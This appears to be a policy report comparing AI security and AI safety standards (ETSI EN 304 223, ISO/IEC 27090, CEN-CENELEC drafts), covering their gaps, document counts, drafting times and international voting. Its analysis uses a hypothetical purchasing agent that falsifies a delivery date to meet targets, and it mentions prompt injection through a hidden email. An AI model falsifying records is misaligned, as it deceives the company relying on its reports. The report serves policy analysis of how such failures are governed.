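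| Enable human oversight (5.1.4-1) | Recommended | Recommended |
| Make outputs easy to assess (5.1.4-2) | Recommended | Recommended |
| Support oversight with technical measures (5.1.4-3) | Required if the company relies on oversight | Required if the company relies on oversight |
| Check and clean inputs (5.2.1-4.1) | Required | Required, but there is nothing malicious to find |
| Test for the behaviour before release (5.2.5-1) | Required, as part of security testing | Absent |
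| Tell users about failure modes (5.3.1-2.1) | Required | Required |
| Help people affected by an incident (5.3.1-3) | Recommended | Absent |
| Log actions (5.4.2-1) | Required | Required |
| Analyse logs (5.4.2-2) | Recommended | Recommended |
| Monitor internal states (5.4.2-3) | Recommended | Absent |
| Monitor changes in behaviour (5.4.2-4) | Recommended | Absent, unless the change could affect security |

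ISO/IEC 27090 has advice on prompt injection for the first case and none aimed at the second. As guidance, it requires nothing in either.

The permissions rule could prevent both falsifications if the company designed the system to do so, for example by having warehouse staff scan each shipment on arrival and letting the agent read the dates but not change them. If the company wants the agent to enter the dates itself, the agent needs permission to write them, and the rule helps much less.

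Human oversight might not catch the false date either. ETSI's guide has a similar example, a chatbot that orders office supplies. It recommends letting staff cancel the orders, because a mistake would have only a low to moderate impact, but that control would do nothing about a false delivery date. For a feature that assembles personalised packages for customers, which carries higher legal and reputational risks, the guide recommends that a person approve each package in advance. A purchasing agent that handles large contracts probably belongs with the customer packages, but the company decides.

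The requirement to tell users about failure modes could help in the second case, because a company that knows its agent sometimes falsifies records to meet targets has to warn the employees who use it. However, ETSI only recommends that developers list potential failure modes in their documentation. An outside developer must give the operator "all necessary information", which arguably includes the fact that the agent is known to falsify records, but neither the developer nor the operator can warn anyone about this behaviour if nobody has tested for it.

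### Gaps in definition and gaps in wording

Removing the attacker changes the result in six of the 14 rows, and all six depend on what counts as a threat, a failure or a security matter. ETSI's EN 304 223 defines threat modelling as a process for dealing with "potential security threats" but never defines a threat. The committee had published ETSI's *AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025) nine months earlier, but EN 304 223 does not list it as a reference.

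Some security professionals read "threat" more broadly to include accidents, and ISO27001security applies it to bugs and power problems. ETSI's guide includes "excessive agency" in its examples of threats, defining it as an AI system's ability to make decisions or act beyond its intended scope. That definition doesn't require an attacker and fits the second case well. But the guide isn't binding, and it introduces its list as vulnerabilities that could lead to attacks, so a company could still defend the narrow reading.

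Standards could close this gap by defining threats to include harmful behaviour by the system itself. The scope of *prEN 18282*, CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard for the EU's AI Act, already lists model flaws alongside attacks.

The provisions on human oversight and log analysis cover both cases but only recommend action, so a company can meet every requirement without noticing the false date, even when an attacker caused it. The logs would contain both the hidden email and the altered record, but nobody would have to read them. Changing "should" to "shall" in provision 5.4.2-2 would help in both cases without any new definition of a threat. It would also add costs, particularly for small companies, which may be why ETSI left the provision as a recommendation.

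Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee, was more positive in Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*. He said the work meant organisations could have "full confidence" in AI systems that are resilient, trustworthy and secure by design. "Full confidence" is too strong, because the manufacturer in the second case could meet every requirement in EN 304 223 and still have false records.

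### Discrimination, manipulation and catastrophe

No provision in EN 304 223 deals with discrimination, the manipulation of people or catastrophic harm. This is unsurprising, since DSIT left safety to other parts of government when it drafted the original code. Some of the security requirements may reduce these harms indirectly.

The ETSI standard does little for people who don't use an AI system. It defines "affected entities" as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. Taken literally, this excludes a job applicant whom an AI system rejects, because the rejection affects the applicant directly. The applicant isn't a user either, so the standard doesn't cover them. This is probably a drafting error, and it makes little practical difference, because the only provision that helps affected entities is a recommendation to support them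 during and after a cybersecurity incident.

The ETSI guide goes further on discrimination. For a chatbot used in hiring, it suggests regularly reviewing a sample of the candidates the chatbot marked as unsuitable, to check whether human reviewers were right to accept or overrule its decisions. This is good advice, but it is one example of how to follow the recommendation on human oversight, so a company that rejected the recommendation would have no reason to do the review.

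On manipulation, the guide considers an openly available language model that someone could adapt to spread misinformation or sway public opinion. It suggests prohibiting this in the licence, training the model to block prohibited uses, and watermarking its output. The licence terms are unlikely to deter anyone running a disinformation campaign, though the other two measures might deter them a little more. ETSI puts misuse outside the guide's scope but argues that measures such as access controls, usage limits and logging will help to reduce it.

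When ETSI announced EN 304 223, it said that an upcoming technical report, TR 104 159, would apply the standard's principles to generative AI, focusing on problems including deepfakes, misinformation and disinformation. It also promised more prescriptive specifications for generative AI where necessary. A technical report does not by itself add requirements to the European Standard.

The standards contain even less about catastrophe. ETSI lists OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, which deals with catastrophic risks from advanced models, among the references for secure design, but a company can meet the standard without following it. The guide recommends that a company offering a large language model consider the emerging risks described in recent reports on general-purpose AI, and it cites the interim edition of what became the *International AI Safety Report*.

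Provision 5.2.1-4.2, on protecting training data and model weights, is the provision most likely to reduce catastrophic risk. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Someone who steals the weights of a powerful model can run it without the developer's monitoring and try to remove its safeguards. The provision requires developers to put "proportionate protections" in place where the weights could be confidential. ETSI does not explain what the protections should be proportionate to, so a developer could base them on the commercial value of the weights and ignore the damage a thief could do with them.

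## How much has security work grown compared with safety work?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the number of AI security standards and AI safety standards. In a small count of documents issued by five bodies since January 2024, 23 are framed around security and 13 around safety. ETSI's committee on securing AI accounts for 16 of the 23, and without it the safety documents would outnumber the security ones.

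### Existing lists and surveys

The largest public list of AI standards may be the *AI Standards Exchange Database*, run by ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications. It holds more than 870 standards and related publications, finished or in progress. ITU sorts them by industry, by the human activity that an AI system automates and by use, so its categories don't separate security standards from safety standards.

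Other lists give different totals. *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, mentions 420 relevant standards in a Canadian database and more than 500 in the UK's AI Standards Hub. These totals depend heavily on what the compilers consider relevant. The UK list includes ISO/IEC standards on privacy in smart cities and on electronic discovery, the search for digital evidence in legal cases.

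Surveys tend to cover either security or safety. ENISA's 2023 report covered cybersecurity, while *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) reviewed safety research, standards and regulation for self-driving cars.

*ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards* (2026), a summary from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes a broader American survey of gaps across the whole field. The survey found standards lacking, insufficient or fragmented on bias, on the origin and history of data, and on how people interact with AI and interpret its output. ANSI's summary doesn't name security as a main gap, which is consistent with security being better covered. However, the data gap also affects security, because records of where data came from would help protect against data poisoning.

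### What the count includes

The count covers numbered documents that ETSI's TC SAI, SC 27, SC 42, JTC 21 and NIST published or were working on between January 2024 and November 2026. It includes some projects that began before 2024, because committees usually publish a project's current stage but not its starting date.

This report classifies standards by their scope clauses where those are public, and by their titles otherwise. This makes the classification less reliable for SC 42, because ISO's June 2026 list of the committee's work gives only titles and stage codes. A title can also be out of date, as the German title of ISO/IEC 27090 was.

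The JTC 21 figures come from *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from ILNAS, Luxembourg's standards institute. In July 2026 the committee had 18 published standards and 35 in development. The count includes only the 17 numbered documents that ILNAS lists as major, because many of the others are probably European editions of SC 42 documents and would be counted twice.

The main source for ETSI is *A view from ETSI TC SAI* (Cadzow, 2025), supplemented by the committee's later publications. NIST has no single committee list, so its row covers its main documents on AI security and on harm from AI.

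Of the 121 documents, 81 count as neither security nor safety. Most of these cover subjects such as terminology, data quality and performance measurement. Four count as both, and the table lists the remaining 36.

| Body | Security, published | Security, in development | Safety, published | Safety, in development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI TC SAI | TR 104 030, 104 048, 104 051, 104 062, 104 066, 104 128, 104 221, 104 222; TS 104 033, 104 050, 104 158-1, 104 158-2, 104 223; EN 304 223 | TR 104 029; TS 104 216 | None | None |
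| SC 27 | ISO/IEC 27090 | None | None | None |
| SC 42 | None | None | TR 5469; TS 12791; ISO/IEC 42005 | TS 22440-1, 22440-2, 22440-3, 22443, 25571, 26312 |
| JTC 21 | None | prEN 18282 | None | prEN 18228, 18283 |
| NIST | AI 100-2; SP 800-218A | Cyber AI Profile; IR 8605, 8605A | AI 100-4 | AI 800-1 |
| Total | 17 | 6 | 4 | 9 |

The stages for SC 42 and JTC 21 date from June and July 2026, so some of their drafts may have come out since.

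Some of these classifications are debatable. ETSI's TR 104 062 covers automated manipulation of voices, faces and other identity data. It counts as security because impersonation is a form of attack, but someone worried about deepfakes could fairly call it a safety document. TR 104 221, which describes the problem of securing AI, is mostly about attacks but also discusses bias and ethics, according to Cadzow.

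Four documents count as both security and safety work. ETSI's TR 104 159, on harm from generative AI, covers subjects ranging from malicious code and disinformation to hallucinations, the false statements that models produce without anyone attacking them. The other three are NIST's profile for generative AI, SC 42's planned guidance on generative AI risks, and SC 42's planned specification on red teaming (testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave).

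### How reclassification changes the security share

The security share is the number of security documents divided by the number of security and safety documents combined. Documents that count as both or neither do not affect it. The share starts at 64% (23 of 36).

| Change to the count | Security | Safety | Security share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 23 | 13 | 64% |
| Privacy documents count as security | 26 | 13 | 67% |
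| Privacy documents count as safety | 23 | 16 | 59% |
| Functional-safety documents count as neither | 23 | 9 | 72% |
| Management-system standards count as safety | 23 | 16 | 59% |
| Documents on oversight, control, incidents and nudging count as safety | 23 | 18 | 56% |
| NIST left out | 18 | 11 | 62% |
| ETSI left out | 7 | 13 | 35% |
| Published documents only | 17 | 4 | 81% |
| Documents in development only | 6 | 9 | 40% |

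The "neither" group initially includes three privacy documents: ISO/IEC 27091, ETSI's TR 104 225 and SC 42's planned specification on removing identifying details from training data. Their classification is debatable. For example, the scope clause of ISO/IEC 27091 refers to "privacy risks", which include both theft by an outsider and careless use by the company that holds the data.

Functional safety concerns equipment that must work correctly to keep people from harm, such as an emergency brake. Its four documents are clearly about safety, but someone mainly interested in chatbots or misalignment might leave them out. The three management-system standards (EN 18286, ISO/IEC 42006 and ISO/IEC 42003) cover how organisations manage AI or how to audit that management, and only part of that work concerns harm.

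The result holds under these three kinds of reclassification. The combination most favourable to security gives it a share of 74%, and the one most favourable to safety gives security 55%. JTC 21 has five unnumbered projects, all on risk management, rights or ethics. Adding them to the starting count as safety documents would lower the security share to 56%.

The choice of committees affects the 64% figure far more. TC SAI, an ETSI committee dedicated to AI security, publishes many short reports. SC 27, a much larger committee, contributes only one security document to the count. The 64% therefore mostly reflects TC SAI's output rather than the work of standards bodies in general.

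Security has 81% of the published documents but only 40% of those in development, so safety work is under way but much less of it has been published. SC 42's guidance on societal and ethical concerns, TS 22443, had reached the approval stage in June 2026. If it has been published since, security's share of published documents falls to 77%.

### How much of the growth is new?

TC SAI held its first meeting in December 2023 and had published 16 documents by May 2025, according to Cadzow. By mid-2026 it had published at least 21, including documents on privacy, transparency and other subjects.

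Cadzow says TC SAI adopted the work programme of an earlier ETSI group that was already studying AI security, so some of the work is older than the committee. iTeh Standards' catalogue page, *SAI*, lists 17 of the committee's documents with ETSI's internal codes. Five of the codes begin with R, which ETSI uses for revisions. One of these five appears to be EN 304 223, a revision of TS 104 223, so the 17 documents include two with nearly the same text.

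The general AI committees also grew. ILNAS's *Trustworthy AI* (2025) listed 39 published standards and 46 projects for SC 42 in November 2025. By July 2026, SC 42 had 44 published standards and 48 projects. Over the same eight months, JTC 21 grew from 15 published standards to 18 and from 27 projects to 35. Most of this work is neither security nor safety under the definitions used here, but it shows that the committees responsible for safety kept taking on projects while ETSI's output grew.

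### The safety standards from 2023

The count leaves out two of the best-known standards on AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, because they came out just before it starts. Connected Automated Driving's *Standards List* dates them to February 2023 and December 2023. SC 42 also published a report on ethical and societal concerns in August 2022. ISO and IEC had therefore published work on AI safety before their first AI security standard appeared in October 2026.

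ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance on managing AI risks. It adapts ISO's general approach to risk management, which focuses on what could stop an organisation from meeting its objectives. Those risks can include harm to the public, but also a failed product or a lawsuit.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. Auditors can certify an organisation against it. A certificate shows that the organisation has the required processes and follows them, but not that a particular chatbot is safe.

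SC 42 has since added ISO/IEC 42005, which explains how to assess an AI system's effects on individuals and society, and ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for the bodies that certify management systems. It has also begun work on ISO/IEC 42003, a guide to putting 42001 into practice.

### Functional safety

Suppose a factory robot uses an AI camera to detect people and stop its arm before it hits them. The camera could miss someone, so the factory needs either evidence that the camera is reliable enough or a separate device that will stop the arm.

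TR 5469, which ISO and IEC published in January 2024, describes using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to guard equipment that AI controls, and using AI to design safety functions. As a technical report, it explains methods and risks but sets no requirements.

The TS 22440 series is supposed to supply the requirements. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples, respectively. SC 42 is writing the series with the IEC committee that handles functional safety in industrial control. Portail Qualité listed it as a project in 2024. In June 2026, all three parts were still at the committee stage, and the period for national bodies to comment on the latest drafts had closed.

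Ullrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning, the further training of a model for a particular task, changes its weights and makes earlier safety checks obsolete. A manufacturer that buys a validated model therefore can't assume the validation still holds after fine-tuning. They conclude that current methods can't deal with the inherent challenges of AI systems, and that safety standards for cars lag behind general AI standards in recognising how much a system's behaviour depends on its data.

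These standards apply even without an attacker, so they are closer to misalignment than the security standards are, but they concern physical equipment with a defined safety function. None of the titles in SC 42's list mentions misalignment or deception. The nearest is TS 8200, on the controllability of automated AI systems, which counts as neither because its title names a property of the system rather than a harm.

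### EN 18286

EN 18286 sets out a quality management system for companies that provide AI systems in the EU, mainly systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. In the draft reproduced in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), "quality" means compliance with every requirement of the Act that applies to providers.

A provider has to work out which rules apply, assign responsibility for meeting them, and control how it designs and tests its systems. It also has to manage suppliers, monitor systems after sale, and report serious incidents. An annex describes how to consult people whose fundamental rights a system could affect.

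EN 18286 counts as neither security nor safety because its scope clause mentions none of these harms. But its introduction says it includes explicit requirements to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It is the clearest case of a document that addresses safety but doesn't count as safety under a test based on scope.

The October 2025 draft of the standard on managing compliance referred readers to prEN 18228, the standard on assessing risks, for more on fundamental rights. A footnote described prEN 18228 as a working draft, which means JTC 21 finished the compliance standard first.

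### prEN 18228

The draft standard CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It defines risk by the probability that harm will occur and the severity of that harm. The provider works through a series of steps:

1. It decides in advance what risks would be acceptable for the system's intended purpose and for foreseeable misuse.
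2. It identifies hazards and the situations in which they could hurt people.
3. It estimates each risk and compares it with the criteria.
4. It reduces risks, checks that the measures work, and evaluates the risk that remains.
5. After release, it collects information and acts on any new problems.

None of this requires an attacker. Foreseeable misuse can be intentional or unintentional and can involve interaction with other AI systems, so the draft could cover some jailbreaks as well as accidents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that providers must also consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness when they identify the characteristics that create risks. This requirement is particularly relevant to agents.

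The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two companies selling similar recruitment tools could therefore choose different limits and both conform. A single limit would be hard to write for products as different as recruitment software and medical devices. However, an assessor can more easily check that a company has criteria than judge whether they are strict enough.

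This looks similar to the provision in EN 304 223 that lets an operator apply its own "corporate risk tolerance", but the two differ in whose losses count. CEN-CENELEC states that prEN 18228 is not for managing risks that organisations face, so a provider can't justify a dangerous product by showing that the provider itself would lose little.

The draft would cover the job applicant whom EN 304 223 leaves out, because unfair rejection can violate the right to non-discrimination. It probably would not cover the manufacturer whose purchasing agent falsified a delivery date, because damage to property counts only when it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and a lost supplier discount is unlikely to do so. An agent that costs a company money can therefore fall outside both the main security standard and the main safety draft.

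### Drafting times

The drafting times in the table can't be fairly compared because the public record doesn't provide a common starting point. Times for the standards under the AI Act run from the European Commission's original request in May 2023, although work on individual drafts may have begun later. Times for the two ETSI documents run from the British consultation in May 2024.

| Document | Subject | Start | Latest recorded milestone | Months |
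|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS 104 223 | Security | May 2024 | Published April 2025 | 11 |
| EN 304 223 | Security | May 2024 | Adopted December 2025 | 19 |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | May 2023 | Approval vote closed June 2026 | 37 |
| prEN 18282 | Security | May 2023 | Public enquiry May 2026 | 36, unfinished |
| prEN 18228 | Risk to people | May 2023 | Public enquiry May 2026 | 36, unfinished |
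| ISO/IEC 27090 | Security | 2022 | Published October 2026 | 46 to 57 |
| ISO/IEC 27091 | Privacy | February 2023 | Final draft July 2026 | 41, unfinished |
| TS 22440 series | Functional safety | 2024 or earlier | Committee stage June 2026 | At least 18, unfinished |

The quickest and slowest finished documents in the table are both about security. ISO/IEC 27090 took at least twice as long as EN 304 223, although they cover many of the same attacks, so the subject alone can't explain the gap. ETSI had a British code to start from, and its procedure differs from ISO's.

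ETSI didn't publish every security document quickly either. Its specification on computing platforms, TS 104 033, was already a project in 2024 and was still in development in November 2025, but had been published by mid-2026.

The last part of the process is easier to compare because both standards needed support from Europe's national standards bodies, and the security standard, EN 304 223, got through it faster. ETSI's draft of EN 304 223 for public enquiry is dated September 2025, and ETSI adopted the standard about three months later, on 8 December. EN 18286 went out for enquiry in October 2025, and its approval vote closed about eight months later, on 11 June 2026.

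ISO's timetables don't seem to favour security. In its April 2026 list of new work, ISO set 36-month schedules for both a proposed SC 27 framework for security evaluation and a proposed framework for describing AI systems (ISO, 2026).

### Security and safety in JTC 21

JTC 21 is a better test of whether security always comes first, because one committee is writing both security and safety standards for the same law under the same procedure. By early 2026, EN 18286 had completed its public enquiry. Nannini and colleagues describe the other six main drafts, including prEN 18282 on cybersecurity and prEN 18228 on risk management, as working drafts that had not yet reached enquiry. The cybersecurity and risk management drafts both entered enquiry in May 2026.

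Security was therefore level with risk management and behind quality management, which counts against the claim that security standards always move faster. Quality management's lead doesn't show that safety was ahead, because a quality management standard mostly concerns a company's procedures and raises fewer arguments about how much harm is acceptable.

ILNAS listed EN 18286 as published in July 2026, while CEN's catalogue page had given 4 August as the publication date. It has been in effect as a harmonised standard since 14 October.

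The other two drafts, prEN 18228 and prEN 18282, seem not to have been published by the end of November. ILNAS still had both in development in July. If their enquiries took about three months, as the one on EN 18286 did, they would have ended around August. CEN and CENELEC have allowed six of the most delayed drafts to go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote, with a target of the last quarter of 2026. Nannini and colleagues don't name the six, but these two are presumably among them. If so, either could be published quickly after a favourable vote, though a draft that did poorly might need another round.

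### What a count of documents misses

A count gives an eight-page report the same weight as a full standard. The 17 ETSI documents that iTeh Standards lists run from 8 to 74 pages, with a median of 22, and EN 304 223 has 16. The draft of prEN 18228 has at least 70, more than four times as many. (About 15 of those pages are definitions, so the extra length isn't all extra protection.)

More than half of ETSI's published security documents are technical reports that contain no requirements, and so is TR 5469 on the safety side. Counting only documents with requirements would be more useful, but it would still give a requirement to keep logs the same weight as a requirement to prove that a robot will stop.

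Weighting the documents by legal force changes the comparison more than weighting them by length. EN 18286 is the only document in the count known to carry a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, and it is in neither the numerator nor the denominator of the security share. Cadzow said in May 2025 that the Commission had not invited ETSI to work on the standards requested for the Act. None of the ETSI committee's 16 security documents came from that request, though they may be useful in contracts.

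Adoption is harder to measure. Companies can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, so those certificates could be counted, but ISO/IEC 27090 doesn't lead to certification, and a company can follow EN 304 223 without telling anyone. One widely used standard could have more effect than ten unused ones, but the published lists don't record use.

The count also understates security work because it leaves out general standards. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists 257 publications and 69 standards in development for SC 27, and the count includes only two of them. Many of the rest also apply to AI systems, which run on ordinary computers and networks. For example, a hospital's good access controls give its AI system some protection even if the hospital doesn't use an AI security standard. ENISA argued in 2023 that general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, on managing information security, could reduce some AI risks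 if organisations had guidance on how to apply them.

The count also excludes older safety standards for cars, medical devices and industrial machinery. These help when AI is part of a product that already has safety rules, but often no such standard covers a general-purpose chatbot or office agent. Other omissions include documents from industry consortia and China's TC260, and the safety frameworks that AI developers write for themselves. Counting these could shift the comparison in either direction.

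## Do security standards win agreement faster, and between whom?

Governments that already cooperate have written and approved security standards quickly, but progress has been slower where the United States and China both have a vote. The two rivals have signed joint statements on AI safety more than once, but those statements required very little of either.

### Five possible reasons

Several features of security could make it easier to agree on than safety. Each leads to a different prediction.

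| Possible reason | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Security specialists already share a vocabulary and committees | Old security committees finish AI standards before younger AI committees do |
| Attacks have an outside culprit | States agree easily unless they suspect one another |
| The same defence helps every state | Rivals agree about as easily as allies |
| Security raises few disputes over values | Drafts meet little opposition, even between very different political systems |
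| A government brings a finished draft | Speed depends on the sponsor, and a sponsored safety draft would be just as fast |

Engineers from AI companies sit on standards committees, and they can help write a standard on data poisoning without admitting any fault, because it treats their companies as victims of an outside attacker. A standard on misalignment implies that the companies' own products may be the problem. Between governments, security standards can be the harder ones to agree on, since the suspected attacker may be one of the governments taking part.

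The argument about shared defence has a similar weakness, because a state may count a rival's improved security as a loss. Checking training data for planted documents works equally well in Nigeria and South Korea, but some of the agencies that write security guidance also belong to intelligence services, and a better-protected Chinese model is harder for American spies to get into. A state would have less reason to want a rival's AI system to run out of control, so the argument favours safety standards for the worst accidents.

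The most intuitive reason security standards would win agreement faster is that they depend less on shared values. Engineers in Beijing and Brussels can agree that an agent should have only the permissions it needs, but they would find it much harder to agree on what counts as discrimination or manipulation.

### Coordination and conflicts of interest

Suppose states A and B have each drafted an AI standard. If both adopt the same draft, their companies can sell in both markets after one set of checks. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the first figure in each pair is A's gain and the second is B's.

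| What the states adopt | Neither has a favourite | Each prefers its own draft | Neither can accept the other's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both adopt A's draft | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, −1 |
| Both adopt B's draft | 3, 3 | 2, 4 | −1, 4 |
| Each adopts its own | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With no favourite, the states have a pure coordination problem. They only need to pick a draft, and a phone call would do it.

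In the middle column, the states still gain from agreeing but disagree about which draft to use. Crooked Timber (2024), an academic blog, calls this a mixed-motive coordination game. Each state prefers its own draft because its companies already follow it and foreign competitors would have to pay to change. Either agreement would be stable, because a state that left it would see its payoff drop from 2 or 4 to 0.

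In the last column, the two states' interests conflict too much for any agreement. Each would rather have no common standard than accept the other's draft, so each keeps its own. A dispute over political censorship could look like this.

Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), argued that international disputes over communications mostly resembled the middle column. States were arguing over which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where one side can gain only if another loses. In the table, (4, 2) and (2, 4) are on the frontier and (0, 0) is not. Krasner thought the states' relative power decided which point they chose.

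In Krasner's cases, states created international rules for allocating radio frequencies and for telecommunications, where none of them could settle matters alone, and the rules changed as national power changed. They created none for radio broadcasting or satellite observation of the Earth, where power was lopsided and states disagreed about basic principles.

The comparison with AI is limited because companies that follow different AI security checklists can still do business, whereas two radio stations on the same frequency drown each other out and so have a strong reason to coordinate. ETSI has also mapped its requirements to American and Singaporean guidance, which makes having several standards less of a burden and weakens the pressure to settle on one.

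The middle column also shows why a finished draft is valuable. If A publishes first and B has nothing ready, B can realistically choose only between 2 and 0, so it takes the 2. A saves time and gets the version it prefers. Britain was in A's position when it took its code of practice to ETSI.

Some safety commitments pose a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does. James Fearon's *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* describes how realist scholars, who stress power and self-interest between states, distinguished this from coordination problems, such as setting telecommunications standards or allying against a common threat. They thought cooperation was harder in a prisoner's dilemma.

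A promise to delay a powerful model until it passes safety tests could easily become a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that secretly broke the promise might gain a lead. By contrast, a company that skips a security control mostly puts itself at risk. This difference would make security standards easier to agree on even if everyone had the same values. It applies much less to safety standards for products such as factory robots, where nobody is racing for a strategic advantage.

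### Who endorsed the 2023 guidelines?

The British guidelines of November 2023 were an early test, and agreement came easily. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), 23 agencies endorsed them. NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* lists the 18 countries they came from:

- **Europe:** Czechia, Estonia, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, Poland and the United Kingdom
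- **The Americas:** Canada, Chile and the United States
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore and South Korea
- **Africa and the Middle East:** Israel and Nigeria

Neither China nor India was among the 18 countries. Ten of the 18 belong to NATO, and Australia, Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with the United States. The group was wider than a military alliance, since it also included Chile, Nigeria and Singapore, but it contained no rival of the United States.

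Chinese participation was always unlikely because the signatories were cybersecurity and intelligence agencies, including America's National Security Agency and South Korea's National Intelligence Service. Such agencies already warn each other about hackers, some of whom work for the Chinese state. NCSC did not say whether anyone had invited China.

The shared vocabulary probably helped agencies agree. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NCSC roll out guidelines for secure AI system development* notes that the text closely followed software security practices that NCSC, NIST and CISA had already published. Agencies that had accepted those practices for ordinary software had little new to argue about. They also took on no obligations, since the guidelines were voluntary.

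The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called this a "truly global effort". It reached five continents, but the agreement was among friendly governments.

### Who votes on an ETSI standard?

ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents EN 304 223 as a global standard. Anyone can use it, but only European national standards bodies could vote on it, and each country's number of votes depended roughly on its size.

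The current rules of ETSI (2026) list 40 countries in and around Europe, with 421 votes in all. France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom have 29 votes each, Iceland and Malta have three each, and the United States and China have none.

American, Chinese and other non-European companies can still join ETSI as associate members and help write a draft, though they can't vote on it at this stage. A company with a European subsidiary may have slightly more influence, because each national delegation must consider all its members' views before deciding how to vote.

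A draft needs 71% of the votes cast. ETSI counts the votes of EU countries and members of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) separately, and that count decides whether those countries adopt the standard. Other countries adopt it if they voted in favour. ETSI's rules included the separate count before the vote on EN 304 223 (ETSI, 2022). Britain had supplied most of the content, but its vote had no effect on whether France or Germany would adopt the standard.

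Under the current weights, the 30 EU and EFTA countries on the list have 343 votes. If all of them voted, blocking a draft would take 100 votes. France, Germany and Italy together have 87, and could reach 100 with the Netherlands' 13.

National bodies probably raised no technical objection to EN 304 223 serious enough to require a second vote. At the time, ETSI gave them 90 days to comment and vote, then held a 60-day second vote if the draft needed one. (ETSI shortened both periods in 2026.) About three months passed between the enquiry draft and adoption, which was too short a time for a second vote.

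This fits the idea that security raises few disputes over values, at least among European countries. Another, simpler explanation is that the standard was voluntary and let companies set their own risk tolerance, so a national body that disliked part of it had little reason to oppose it.

Under ETSI's *NSOs Guide* (2023), only standards bodies from the European Economic Area can vote on standards that the European Commission requests in support of EU law. This excludes Britain and Switzerland. Britain could vote on EN 304 223, which the Commission had not requested, but it could not have voted on a requested version.

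DSIT had also chosen ETSI partly for its speed, although some respondents to the consultation wanted DSIT to work through other standards bodies or put more effort into American and EU initiatives. EN 304 223 was therefore agreed quickly partly because DSIT chose a fast organisation, and a sponsor of a safety standard could have done the same.

### Who votes in SC 27?

China has a vote in SC 27, the ISO/IEC subcommittee responsible for ISO/IEC 27090. In August 2026, SC 27 had 55 participating members, which vote on its work, and 39 observers, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. China's vote counts the same as any other participating member's. The final draft also goes to ISO's wider membership for a vote under the two-thirds and one-quarter rules.

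Chinese experts also help run the committee, leading its advisory groups on strategy and operations. Working group 4, which drafted ISO/IEC 27090, has a Canadian convenor whose support team includes one expert from China's standards body and one from its American counterpart. Specialists from the two countries share routine committee work despite their governments' rivalry.

ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years, and the rivalry may or may not have added some months to that. Long projects are normal at ISO, and ISO27001security attributes them to the effort of getting everyone to agree. Without China, SC 27 would still have more than 50 voting members to satisfy.

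Publication shows that a committee containing both the United States and China can finish an AI security standard. It doesn't prove that both countries supported the text, because one large country can't block an ISO draft alone.

The finished standard, ISO/IEC 27090, contains guidance but no requirements, so a member could accept a passage it disliked with little consequence. It also leaves out most of the harms that governments argue about. The reason for this narrow scope was unclear, according to ISO27001security. The 55 countries may have been able to agree only on guidance about attacks on AI systems, although SC 27's responsibility for security would also explain the scope.

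SC 42's record makes it harder to argue that security standards come first when both the United States and China vote. Both countries also belong to SC 42, which published ISO/IEC 23894 and the certifiable ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023, ahead of the older security committee's ISO/IEC 27090. Work on the two SC 42 standards probably began earlier, so their earlier publication doesn't show that SC 42 works faster.

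SC 42 reached agreement partly by avoiding disputes over values. ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation decide what counts as a fair or acceptable system. Committees can therefore agree on safety standards that cover only procedure, but such standards may do little to prevent a particular harm.

### What have the summits agreed?

Rival countries have agreed fastest in declarations, and the best-known one is about safety. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the EU.

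The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, deliberately or by accident. They cited the difficulty of keeping such models in line with human intent, a problem close to misalignment.

Less than four weeks after bringing the United States and China together on AI safety, Britain published its AI security guidelines without China. Its security agency had worked on them with a friendlier group of countries. This suggests that security is not always the easier subject to agree on.

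Countries agreed on the Bletchley Declaration quickly partly because it asked for little. Its signatories promised to study the risks, cooperate and meet again, but they set no test for models to pass and no date for writing one. Reaching agreement also probably took longer than the summit's two days, since diplomats normally negotiate such texts beforehand.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, shows how agreement can shrink when the text becomes more specific. Ministers there said they would work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed, but China did not. The thresholds may not be why China didn't sign, though they would have been a step towards the detail a standard needs.

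Allies split at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. About 60 countries and organisations, including China and the EU, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, used the summit to attack excessive regulation. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

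Britain published its AI security code 11 days before the summit ended and renamed its AI Safety Institute three days afterwards, so its refusal to sign fits a wider move towards security. The refusal also shows that allies don't always agree on AI, since France hosted the summit and Germany signed.

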